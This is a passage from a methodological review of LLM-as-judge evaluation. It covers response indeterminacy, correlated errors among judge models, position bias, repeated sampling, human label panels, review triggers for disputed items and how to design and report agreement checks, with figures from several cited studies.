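If 30% of responses are open and the configurations label anywhere from 10% to 90% of those as harmful, the spread is 24 points. That is about the same as DeepSeek V3's spread, even though the configurations in this example agree completely about which verdicts are reasonable.

We can't tell from forced-choice verdicts whether this has happened. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can recover the response sets from these verdicts only if the task is fully specified, meaning the instructions cover what to do when several ratings seem right. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of response sets and ways of choosing from them would produce the same verdicts.

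Their experiments suggest that judge models resolve open cases differently. They asked eight language models for both kinds of rating on 11 tasks, sampling each model ten times per item. They then estimated how often a model that had chosen a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Two judges can therefore give different verdicts even when they would accept similar ratings.

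Indeterminacy could greatly affect which judge is chosen. In a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight judges when Guerdan and colleagues compared its forced choices with people's, but first when they used response sets. However, they had no response sets from people and reconstructed them under a range of assumptions about how people choose. Response sets collected from people might change the ranking less.

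Some of the disagreements above look like indeterminacy. *MÖVE* reports that, in disputed cases of faithfulness, GPT-4o Mini rejected answers unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that could be inferred. Both are defensible readings of "faithful to the source". Similarly, whether sound financial advice counts as safe may depend on whether safety means avoiding bad advice or leaving financial advice to professionals.

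Copyright is another likely case. Zhang suggests that its large spread reflects responses whose harmfulness is open to dispute, such as paraphrases of protected text. Defining harm as "actionable information" probably makes this worse. That definition suits instructions for building a weapon, but someone who requests a copyrighted passage wants the text itself. A loose paraphrase gives them more than a refusal would, but it doesn't obviously enable them to do anything.

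Human graders can also produce wide spreads. BenGER's three reviewers had an average spread of 23.9 points, or 5.2 points on the German 18-point grading scale, even though they were legally trained and used the same rubric. Nagl and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams with an average spread of 6.47 points. Hufeld's spread is larger, but spread tends to increase with the number of graders. Dividing each spread by $d_2$ for its panel size gives estimated standard deviations of 3.1 points for BenGER and 1.7 for Hufeld, so the BenGER reviewers probably disagreed more.

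Wide human spreads are consistent with indeterminacy but don't prove it, since people can also be careless, tired or unusually strict. *MÖVE* reports that people typically reach alphas of 0.4 to 0.7 on tasks such as judging faithfulness, similar to its LLM judges, and infers that much of the disagreement comes from the task. Similar alphas are weak evidence for this, because people and judges could be disagreeing about different outputs. The evidence would be stronger if the same outputs divided both groups.

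Asking each configuration for its response sets would test the explanation more directly. If the response sets match while the single verdicts differ, the rubric needs a rule for open cases, and a better judge model would not help. If the response sets differ too, the configurations are applying different standards. Zhang collected only single verdicts and no human labels, so it isn't yet clear which of these explains the 39.6-point spread on copyright.

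## Can configurations agree closely and still be wrong?

Judge configurations can agree closely and still be wrong if they make the same mistakes. If every configuration gives a summary a 4 when it deserves a 2, the item spread is zero, but each score is two points too high.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose item $i$ has a right score $t_i$. Each configuration's error can then be split into two parts:

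$$s_{ic} = t_i + u_i + v_{ic}$$

Here $u_i$ is the error that all configurations share on item $i$, and $v_{ic}$ is configuration $c$'s own independent error. If the total error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two configurations' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $u_i$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and $v_{ic}$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

Subtracting one configuration's score from another's removes both $t_i$ and $u_i$, so only the independent errors affect the spread. If these are normally distributed, the expected item spread is

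$$E(R_i) = d_2(k)\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.75$, the spread is half what it would be if the errors were independent, although each configuration is just as wrong. The table below covers four configurations with $\sigma = 1$. The right scores also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the errors. Typical error means the root mean square distance from the right score.

| $\rho$ | Expected item spread | ICC | Typical error of one configuration | Typical error of the average of all four |
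|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

As $\rho$ rises, the spread shrinks and the ICC rises, which would normally be read as better agreement, but the average of the four scores becomes less accurate. The ICC rises because it counts the shared error as a real difference between items, as it did with the length bias in Kishore's simulated scores.

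Other measures of agreement have the same limitation. If the right scores were $t_i + u_i$ and there were no shared error, the table of scores would be the same, so any statistic calculated from the table alone would have the same value in both cases.

Yes-or-no verdicts can hide shared errors too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same one is

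$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this would happen 5.5% of the time. Comparing their verdicts would not reveal these shared errors, because the models agree.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

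When an evaluator averages $k$ scores, the independent errors tend to cancel but the shared error remains. The variance of the error in the average is $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. With $k_{eff}$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/k_{eff}$, so the effective number of judges is

$$k_{eff} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with $\rho = 0.5$ count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

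The formula assumes that all judges have equally large errors and equal weight. If the correlation between judges' errors differs from pair to pair, $\rho$ is the mean over all pairs. The formula is only a guide for majority votes, because the accuracy of a vote also depends on how often three or more judges err together.

A correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same on every item. Nine judges that are all one point too lenient could have $\rho = 0$ and count as nine independent judges, but their average would still be a point too high. Estimating $\rho$ requires right answers for at least a sample of items, because judges' scores also correlate when the judges are right.

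Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Kohli estimated that a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had been just as accurate but had erred independently. It was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%.

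All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, because a judge counts as wrong whenever it differs from even a narrow human majority. To check this, Kohli made the same calculation for people, using ten labels per pair drawn from their answers. Across three datasets, those ten labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The LLM judges' correlations were higher, at 0.33 to 0.39, so ambiguity probably explains only part of them. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent votes.

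The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature for all nine judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of task and found that they counted as 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. In estimating how people's labels divide, for example 60% for one label and 40% for another, the 32 judges together were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

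Repeated calls to one judge add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling the same judge several times at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges, errors across calls correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five calls were therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent judge for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

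Yang and colleagues cite the smallest Qwen3 model as an example of how little juries gain when errors are correlated. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But because the model was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have been expected to lower its accuracy to about 43%. Better evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' predictions for all the juries, which had a median error on LLMBar of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation. Juries that mixed models also did worse than would be expected if their errors were independent.

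### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset had 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance.

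Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

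*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested judges more directly, using nine judge models to mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for the tested model's accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

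In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore lead to fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect from disagreement.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for models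 from different families.

### When is agreement a usable sign of accuracy?

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant wrote their own prompts and ran each assigned question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

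In all twelve combinations of model, prompting method and benchmark that Ding analysed, the majority answer was more likely to be right on questions with higher agreement. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for GPT-4.1-mini on AIME.

| Model on GPQA | All majority answers wrong | Wrong when at least 80% of answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
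| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 52% | 48% |

High agreement was informative for GPT-4.1-mini, but it barely changed the odds that GPT-4.1 was correct. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results.

Different prompts often led to the same mistakes. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tested the question, although each question had only two or three participants on average. Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some of these shared errors may come from the questions rather than the models.

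Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same GPT-4.1 data to examine why wrong answers agree. They used other participants' runs to estimate how each model's wrong answers to a question were distributed, then simulated independent answers from that distribution. The simulations reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Most of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA could therefore arise because the model tends to choose the same wrong option.

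Agreement was much more useful in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different companies independently solved each problem, and Liu used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by one of the models. On AIME 2024, this selected a correct solution for 56.7% of the problems, the highest rate possible with those solutions. Using that model's own most common answer reached 36.7%, and having it score its solutions reached 30.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the four-model method also beat both alternatives on six other benchmarks.

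An AIME problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so independent mistakes rarely coincide. Liu found no AIME problem on which all the models gave the same wrong answer, but they did so on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

LLM judges usually have far fewer possible verdicts. If the verdict must be yes or no, two judges that are both wrong always agree. Judges also read the same response, so a confident tone could mislead both, whereas Liu's models didn't see each other's solutions.

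Both Liu and Yang and colleagues model correlated errors by letting the probability of a right answer vary between items. With yes-or-no verdicts, the probability that all $k$ judges are wrong is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(1-a)m+j}{m+j}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

where $a$ is each judge's accuracy. Replacing $1-a$ with $a$ gives the probability that all are right. For four judges that are each right 80% of the time, the model gives these results:

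| Error correlation | Unanimous verdicts | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 9.9% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 16.3% |

The third panel agrees twice as often as the first, but its unanimous verdicts are about 40 times as likely to be wrong. They are hardly more reliable than a single judge's verdicts, which are wrong 20% of the time.

### Consistent judges with a position bias

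A judge that always picks the response shown first will return the same verdict every time if the order doesn't change. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave very consistent verdicts but strongly preferred one position. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins was from one half.

| Judge | Consistency across repeated calls | Position bias |
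|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency and the strongest position bias of any judge in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a position bias of only 0.002.

The bias figures may be too high if ties count as losses for the first position. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported bias of 0.057. Without ties, its verdicts would have to change with the order on at least 11.4% of pairs, but the reported rate is 7.7%. The two figures come from separate tests, so differences between the items could also explain the mismatch.

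Two configurations that show the responses in the same order can share a position bias and still agree. Adding a configuration with the reverse order would expose the bias. In general, comparing configurations can reveal an error only if they differ in something that affects it. Twelve rewordings of a prompt are unlikely to reveal a preference for long answers if none of them changes how the judge treats length.

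When Ding rearranged the answer options in 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35% of the questions. The agreement between its repeated answers therefore depended partly on where the options appeared.

Reversing the order works without human labels because the better response stays better when it moves. Gorbett and colleagues similarly use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The evaluator can't tell this from the scores alone, and also has to know that exactly one of the claims is true.

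The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors.

### What human labels add

Human labels can reveal an error that all the judges share, provided people don't make the same error. In the equation for $s_{ic}$, a person is like one more configuration whose errors are probably less correlated with those of the others. If people and judges both overrate long answers, comparing their scores won't reveal it.

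Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much the result can depend on which people supply the labels. SummEval is a set of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average:

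| Quality | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 |

An evaluator with only the expert labels might consider this judge fairly accurate, while one with only the crowdworkers' labels would consider it useless.

The crowdworkers weren't scoring at random, since each one's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The reliability of the panel's average for coherence was 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the experts. But the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Using a larger judge didn't help either. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest one tested, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation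 with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Both panels had the same instructions, so at least one of them probably wasn't measuring the intended qualities. High agreement within each panel couldn't show which one. The experts could agree more easily because they scored the summaries twice and could see their colleagues' first scores before the second round.

A more informative comparison for ranking the 16 systems is how much of the variance in each panel's scores the system that wrote the summary explains. This share was 18–34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce, so the crowdworkers' labels are of little use for ranking. This doesn't prove that the experts ranked the systems correctly, and Narayanan does not identify why the panels differed.

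Combining people's labels into one can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, on tasks such as summarizing code, combined labels often make LLM judges appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. An evaluator who keeps the separate labels can see whether there was a human consensus for the judge to match.

When several judges differ from the human labels in the same way, the cause may lie outside the judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of automated judge. The paper's data can't show why, but it lists several possible causes, including the judges' shared training, conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric didn't state, and disagreement among the raters.

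### Disagreement proves more than agreement

If a question has one right answer, the size of a disagreement sets a minimum for the error. When two scores differ by $R$, their distances from the right score add up to at least $R$, so at least one score is off by $R/2$ or more. Similarly, if two configurations give different yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of items, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one configuration is wrong on 10% of items or more.

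The same argument applies to averages. Zhang's prompts gave harmful rates of 13.3% and 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. If there is a single true rate, at least one of these rates is off by at least 12 points. The argument doesn't hold for responses with several reasonable ratings.

A small spread does not limit how large the error can be. To conclude that close agreement makes a large error unlikely, an evaluator needs evidence that the configurations' errors are reasonably independent.

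*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to detect inaccurate ones automatically. The evaluator chooses a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible set of correct answers would let every judge reach it. If none would, at least one judge must be below the minimum. The alarm needs no human labels and never gives a false positive. In a related test, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) needed only 25 MT-Bench comparisons to show that two judges could not both be more than 46% accurate on each of the three possible verdicts. That paper also acknowledges that logic alone can never detect judges that agree on a wrong answer.

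The main defence of agreement checks is that a wide spread can reveal an unreliable set-up before anyone pays for human labels, which usually cost more than running a few extra configurations. Disagreement also shows which items people should examine first. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two LLM judges marked models' answers. In one test, human raters disagreed about whether the answer was right on 27% of the items that divided the judges, 8.4 times the rate on items where the judges agreed. But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so an agreement check would miss many wrong verdicts.

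In Kohli's results, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label was wrong on about 251 of those. If people checked and corrected every disputed pair, they would fix about 90% of the panel's errors while reviewing 68% of the items. The other 29 errors were unanimous, so comparing the nine verdicts would not reveal them.

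## How should an agreement check be designed and reported?

An evaluator should make most of the decisions in an agreement check before looking at any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to drop the configuration that disagrees most, or to report whichever measure looks best. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the criterion. Write down what the metric means, what each grade requires and how to treat doubtful cases. Also state what the scores are for, since that determines which measure matters and how much disagreement is tolerable.
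2. List the acceptable configurations. Each should be one that the evaluator would have been willing to use alone. If both the prompt and the judge model are open to choice, pair every prompt with every model, because nobody can separate the two effects if they change together.
3. Choose items from across the quality range. If nearly all the items are excellent or harmless, the configurations can agree without distinguishing anything. An evaluator can add poor or harmful items to the check, but should leave them out of any published average.
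4. Score every item under every configuration. If that costs too much, score fewer items rather than giving different items to different configurations.
5. Repeat some calls with nothing changed, to measure run-to-run noise.
6. Keep the judges' raw replies, and count the unreadable verdicts separately for each configuration.

Raw replies are worth keeping even when the harness can read every verdict, because they can show that a judge's score doesn't match its reasoning. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a RAND Corporation tool for testing LLM judges. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 for judging records of AI agents at work because Sonnet's scores often didn't match its written reasoning.

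It also helps to list the grades each configuration uses. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 judge models graded 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions from 0 to 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, so it was in effect grading pass or fail.

### How many repeated calls are enough?

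A few repeats are enough to estimate how noisy a judge is, but settling a close verdict can take dozens.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judge models three times each with the same prompts and settings. The judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and which of two chatbots did better in a conversation. Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs was:

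| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in alpha, which makes sense because extra runs make the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

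To measure the noise level, an evaluator should therefore spread the repeats over many items. With two calls on each of 100 items, the evaluator can estimate the standard deviation (SD) of the noise to within about 14%, if the noise is normally distributed and similar on all items. If a few items are much noisier than the rest, the evaluator needs more items.

Settling individual verdicts takes more trials. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times. The study then measured how often the majority verdict in smaller samples of those trials matched the 50-trial verdict. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and eleven trials 95%.

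Those are averages over easy and difficult questions. For the 15 questions with the least stable verdicts, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract could be read as promising 95% after 15 trials on such questions, but its detailed results don't support that.)

If a judge prefers response A in 90% of calls, a majority of three calls favours A 97% of the time. If it prefers A in 60% of calls, a majority of three favours A 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75%. A fixed number of calls is therefore more than clear cases need and too few for close ones. The study suggests starting with five to ten trials and running 20 to 50 on borderline questions, and it recommends marking a question as uncertain if more than 20% of its trials go against the majority.

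Most evaluations would probably need fewer than eleven trials, because the study deliberately paired responses of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The study also randomised the order of the responses, so some of the changes in verdict may come from position bias rather than noise. The 50-trial majority is only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared majority votes with human labels. On the summaries, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run, depending on the judge, a modest gain for tripling the number of runs.

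### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most probable word instead of sampling from several likely ones. This reduces run-to-run noise but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the share of verdicts that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining noise to rounding and to how the provider's servers group requests.

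At temperature zero, a judge's answer probabilities still depend on the prompt and the model. If a new wording makes "B" slightly more likely than "A", the judge will switch to B and return it almost every time. Temperature zero can therefore make each configuration consistent with itself without making the configurations agree more with each other.

In the Thai bar-exam study, all 26 judges had the same prompt and a temperature of zero, yet their average scores for three disputed answers ranged from 2.3 to 8.5 out of 10. Prompt wording can also change verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, and 5 of the 20 majority verdicts changed. Some of those changes may be noise, since each majority came from only 20 trials.

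Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling also makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average of the sampled runs, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

Temperature zero calls for caution mainly because it hides close calls. A judge that would split 55 to 45 with sampling may return the same verdict every time at temperature zero. The noise floor should come from repeats at the temperature the final evaluation will use. If that temperature is zero, a few sampled calls can still show which verdicts were close.

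### Sending disputed items to people

Essay exams have long called for another reading when two readers disagree. Hill (2001) describes a strict rule, under which readers reread any essay whose scores differ in any of several areas, such as the five that Pennsylvania scored. Under a looser rule, they reread an essay only if its total scores differ by, say, three points or more. Stricter rules give more accurate scores but require more rereading.

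The item spread can trigger a human review of LLM judges' scores in the same way. Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing*, had three judge models score answers from 0 to 5. They flagged an answer for review when its highest score was at least 3 points above its lowest.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, used a tighter rule to build HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses to attempts to get around models' safety training. A person and two LLM judges scored each response from 1 to 10. If the spread was more than 2 points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the judges' scores, so those scores couldn't influence the final label.

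Human raters use similar rules. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) scored chatbot advice from 0 to 3 and discussed any response on which their scores differed by 2 points or more. The triggering gap is 67% of the scale's width for the chatbot advice, compared with 60% for the Arabic answers and just over 22% for HAJailBench.

The Arabic rule flagged 561 of 2,880 answers, or 19%. Many of these flags reflected differences in how harshly the judges scored rather than difficult answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge in 81% of the flagged cases, with an average score of 2.6, compared with 3.8 and 3.7 for the other two judges. Subtracting each judge's average severity before applying the rule would probably have given the reviewers a more useful list.

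The reviewers also found real faults in the flagged answers. For instance, 63 contained reasoning in Chinese or Japanese, although the instructions required Arabic only. Some judges had missed this because the final answer was correct.

### Do flagged items contain more errors?

None of these three projects shows whether flagged items contained more errors than the rest. Alsubhi and colleagues reviewed only the flagged answers, so the error rate for the others is unknown. A low flag rate doesn't indicate good answers either. Yi, one of the three lowest-scoring models in the study, had the second-lowest flag rate, presumably because the judges agreed that many of its answers were bad.

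Kohli's nine judges provide better evidence. Their majority label was wrong roughly four times as often on sentence pairs where the judges disagreed as on the rest.

*When raters disagree, then what* (2002) examined whether the third-rater rule in the Test of Spoken English had caught all the anomalous ratings from a 1997 session. A rule based on differences between raters can't detect the error when two raters are both too generous to the same speaker.

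To estimate what a trigger misses, an evaluator should also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged items, without telling them which items were flagged. If the reviewers find no errors in 100 unflagged items, the error rate among all unflagged items is probably below 3%.

### A fixed trigger depends on panel size

Suppose each configuration independently makes a large error on 5% of items, and one such error is enough to trigger a review. With three configurations, at least one makes a large error on

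$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

of the items. With twelve configurations, the share is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

The twelve configurations are individually no worse than the three, but reviewers would have to read more than three times as many items. The increase is smaller if configurations tend to err on the same items.

One remedy is to raise the trigger as the panel grows, using the critical values of the studentized range. If the scores for an item differ only by noise, a trigger of 3.3 SDs flags 5% of items with three configurations but more than 40% with twelve. Keeping the rate at 5% with twelve configurations requires a trigger of 4.6 SDs.

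Another option is to flag an item only when at least two configurations differ from the rest. With twelve configurations and the same 5% error rate, two or more make a large error on about 12% of items. This rule ignores cases where only one configuration differs, though that one may occasionally be right. An evaluator with a fixed reviewing budget could instead rank the items by spread and send people as many of the most disputed ones as the budget allows.

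### Leaving out one configuration at a time

A single configuration can cause most of the disagreement in a panel. The evaluator checks for this by removing each configuration in turn and recalculating the measure.

In the Thai bar-exam study, three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers as the LLM judges. Their alpha was only 0.36, compared with 0.77 for a panel of three leading judge models. The published scores also give the mean item spread for the examiners with each one left out:

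| Examiner left out | Mean item spread (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.43 |
| A | 0.77 |
| B | 2.17 |
| C | 1.93 |

With three raters, leaving one out necessarily reduces the mean spread by a third on average, here to 1.62. Leaving out examiner A reduces it much further and raises alpha to 0.76. For the panel of three judge models, alpha stays between 0.73 and 0.80 whichever model is left out.

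Akarajaradwong and colleagues also calculated alpha with three answers left out. It was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judge models, so almost all of the gap between people and models came from those three answers. Each had the right legal conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. Examiner A gave them 1 or 2 points, and the other two examiners gave them 6 to 8.

Examiner A wasn't necessarily wrong. The official grading rules award at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't say how to classify a missing citation. The right response is to add a rule and keep the examiner. The LLM judges' scores would hardly have revealed this gap, since 22 of the 26 judges gave these answers an average of 5 or more, which is closer to the scores from the majority of examiners.

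If several configurations share a prompt or a judge model, the evaluator should also leave out the whole group, as with the third wordings in Zhang's HarmBench study.

### Planting changes with known effects

A judge that labels every response safe will have perfect agreement across all prompts. To rule this out, an evaluator can edit some items in ways that should change the verdict and others in ways that shouldn't.

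RAND's tool automates this. It uses a language model to rewrite a response so that the correct label flips, and makes other versions that differ only in layout, wording or length. It also creates new responses for each grade on a scale. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on student essays, HarmBench and FORTRESS, a benchmark of resistance to misuse. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the judges:

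| Change | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Meaning altered so the label flips | 50% | 63% | not tested |

On FORTRESS, the judges labeled exact copies correctly 83% of the time but detected only half of the changes that should have flipped the label. A test of stability alone would have missed this weakness. Each test used only about ten responses per judge, so the percentages are rough.

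Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. The essay results are not good evidence for this, because judges did about as badly on exact copies as on essays with a new layout. A judge whose grade differs from the expected one will fail the test whether or not the layout affects it. The evaluator should isolate the effect of an edit by comparing the judge's verdict on the edited item with its verdict on the original.

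Planted changes can also show which way a judge errs. In a test on 16 records of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 69% of the violations that the researchers had added and accepted 94% of the records they had edited to comply with the rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% and accepted 75%. Both judges were 81% accurate overall, but Claude Opus 4.5's errors were mostly missed violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly false alarms.

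People should check the planted changes before using them. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added violations, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with its edits.

### Choosing measures and writing the report

| Question | Measure or check |
|---|---|
| How far could another configuration move the published average? | Spread of means, beside the noise floor |
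| How far could it move one item's score? | Mean item spread |
| Do the configurations flag the same items? | Kappa or alpha, with agreement for each label |
| Is the disagreement mainly about severity? | Absolute ICC compared with consistency ICC |
| Would a ranking or a pass-or-fail result change? | Pair-reversal share, or share of configuration pairs that differ at the pass mark |
| Would more prompts, models or runs help most? | Variance components |
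| Does one configuration cause the disagreement? | Leaving out each configuration in turn |
| Does the judge respond to real differences? | Planted changes |
| Are the scores right? | Human labels for a random subset |

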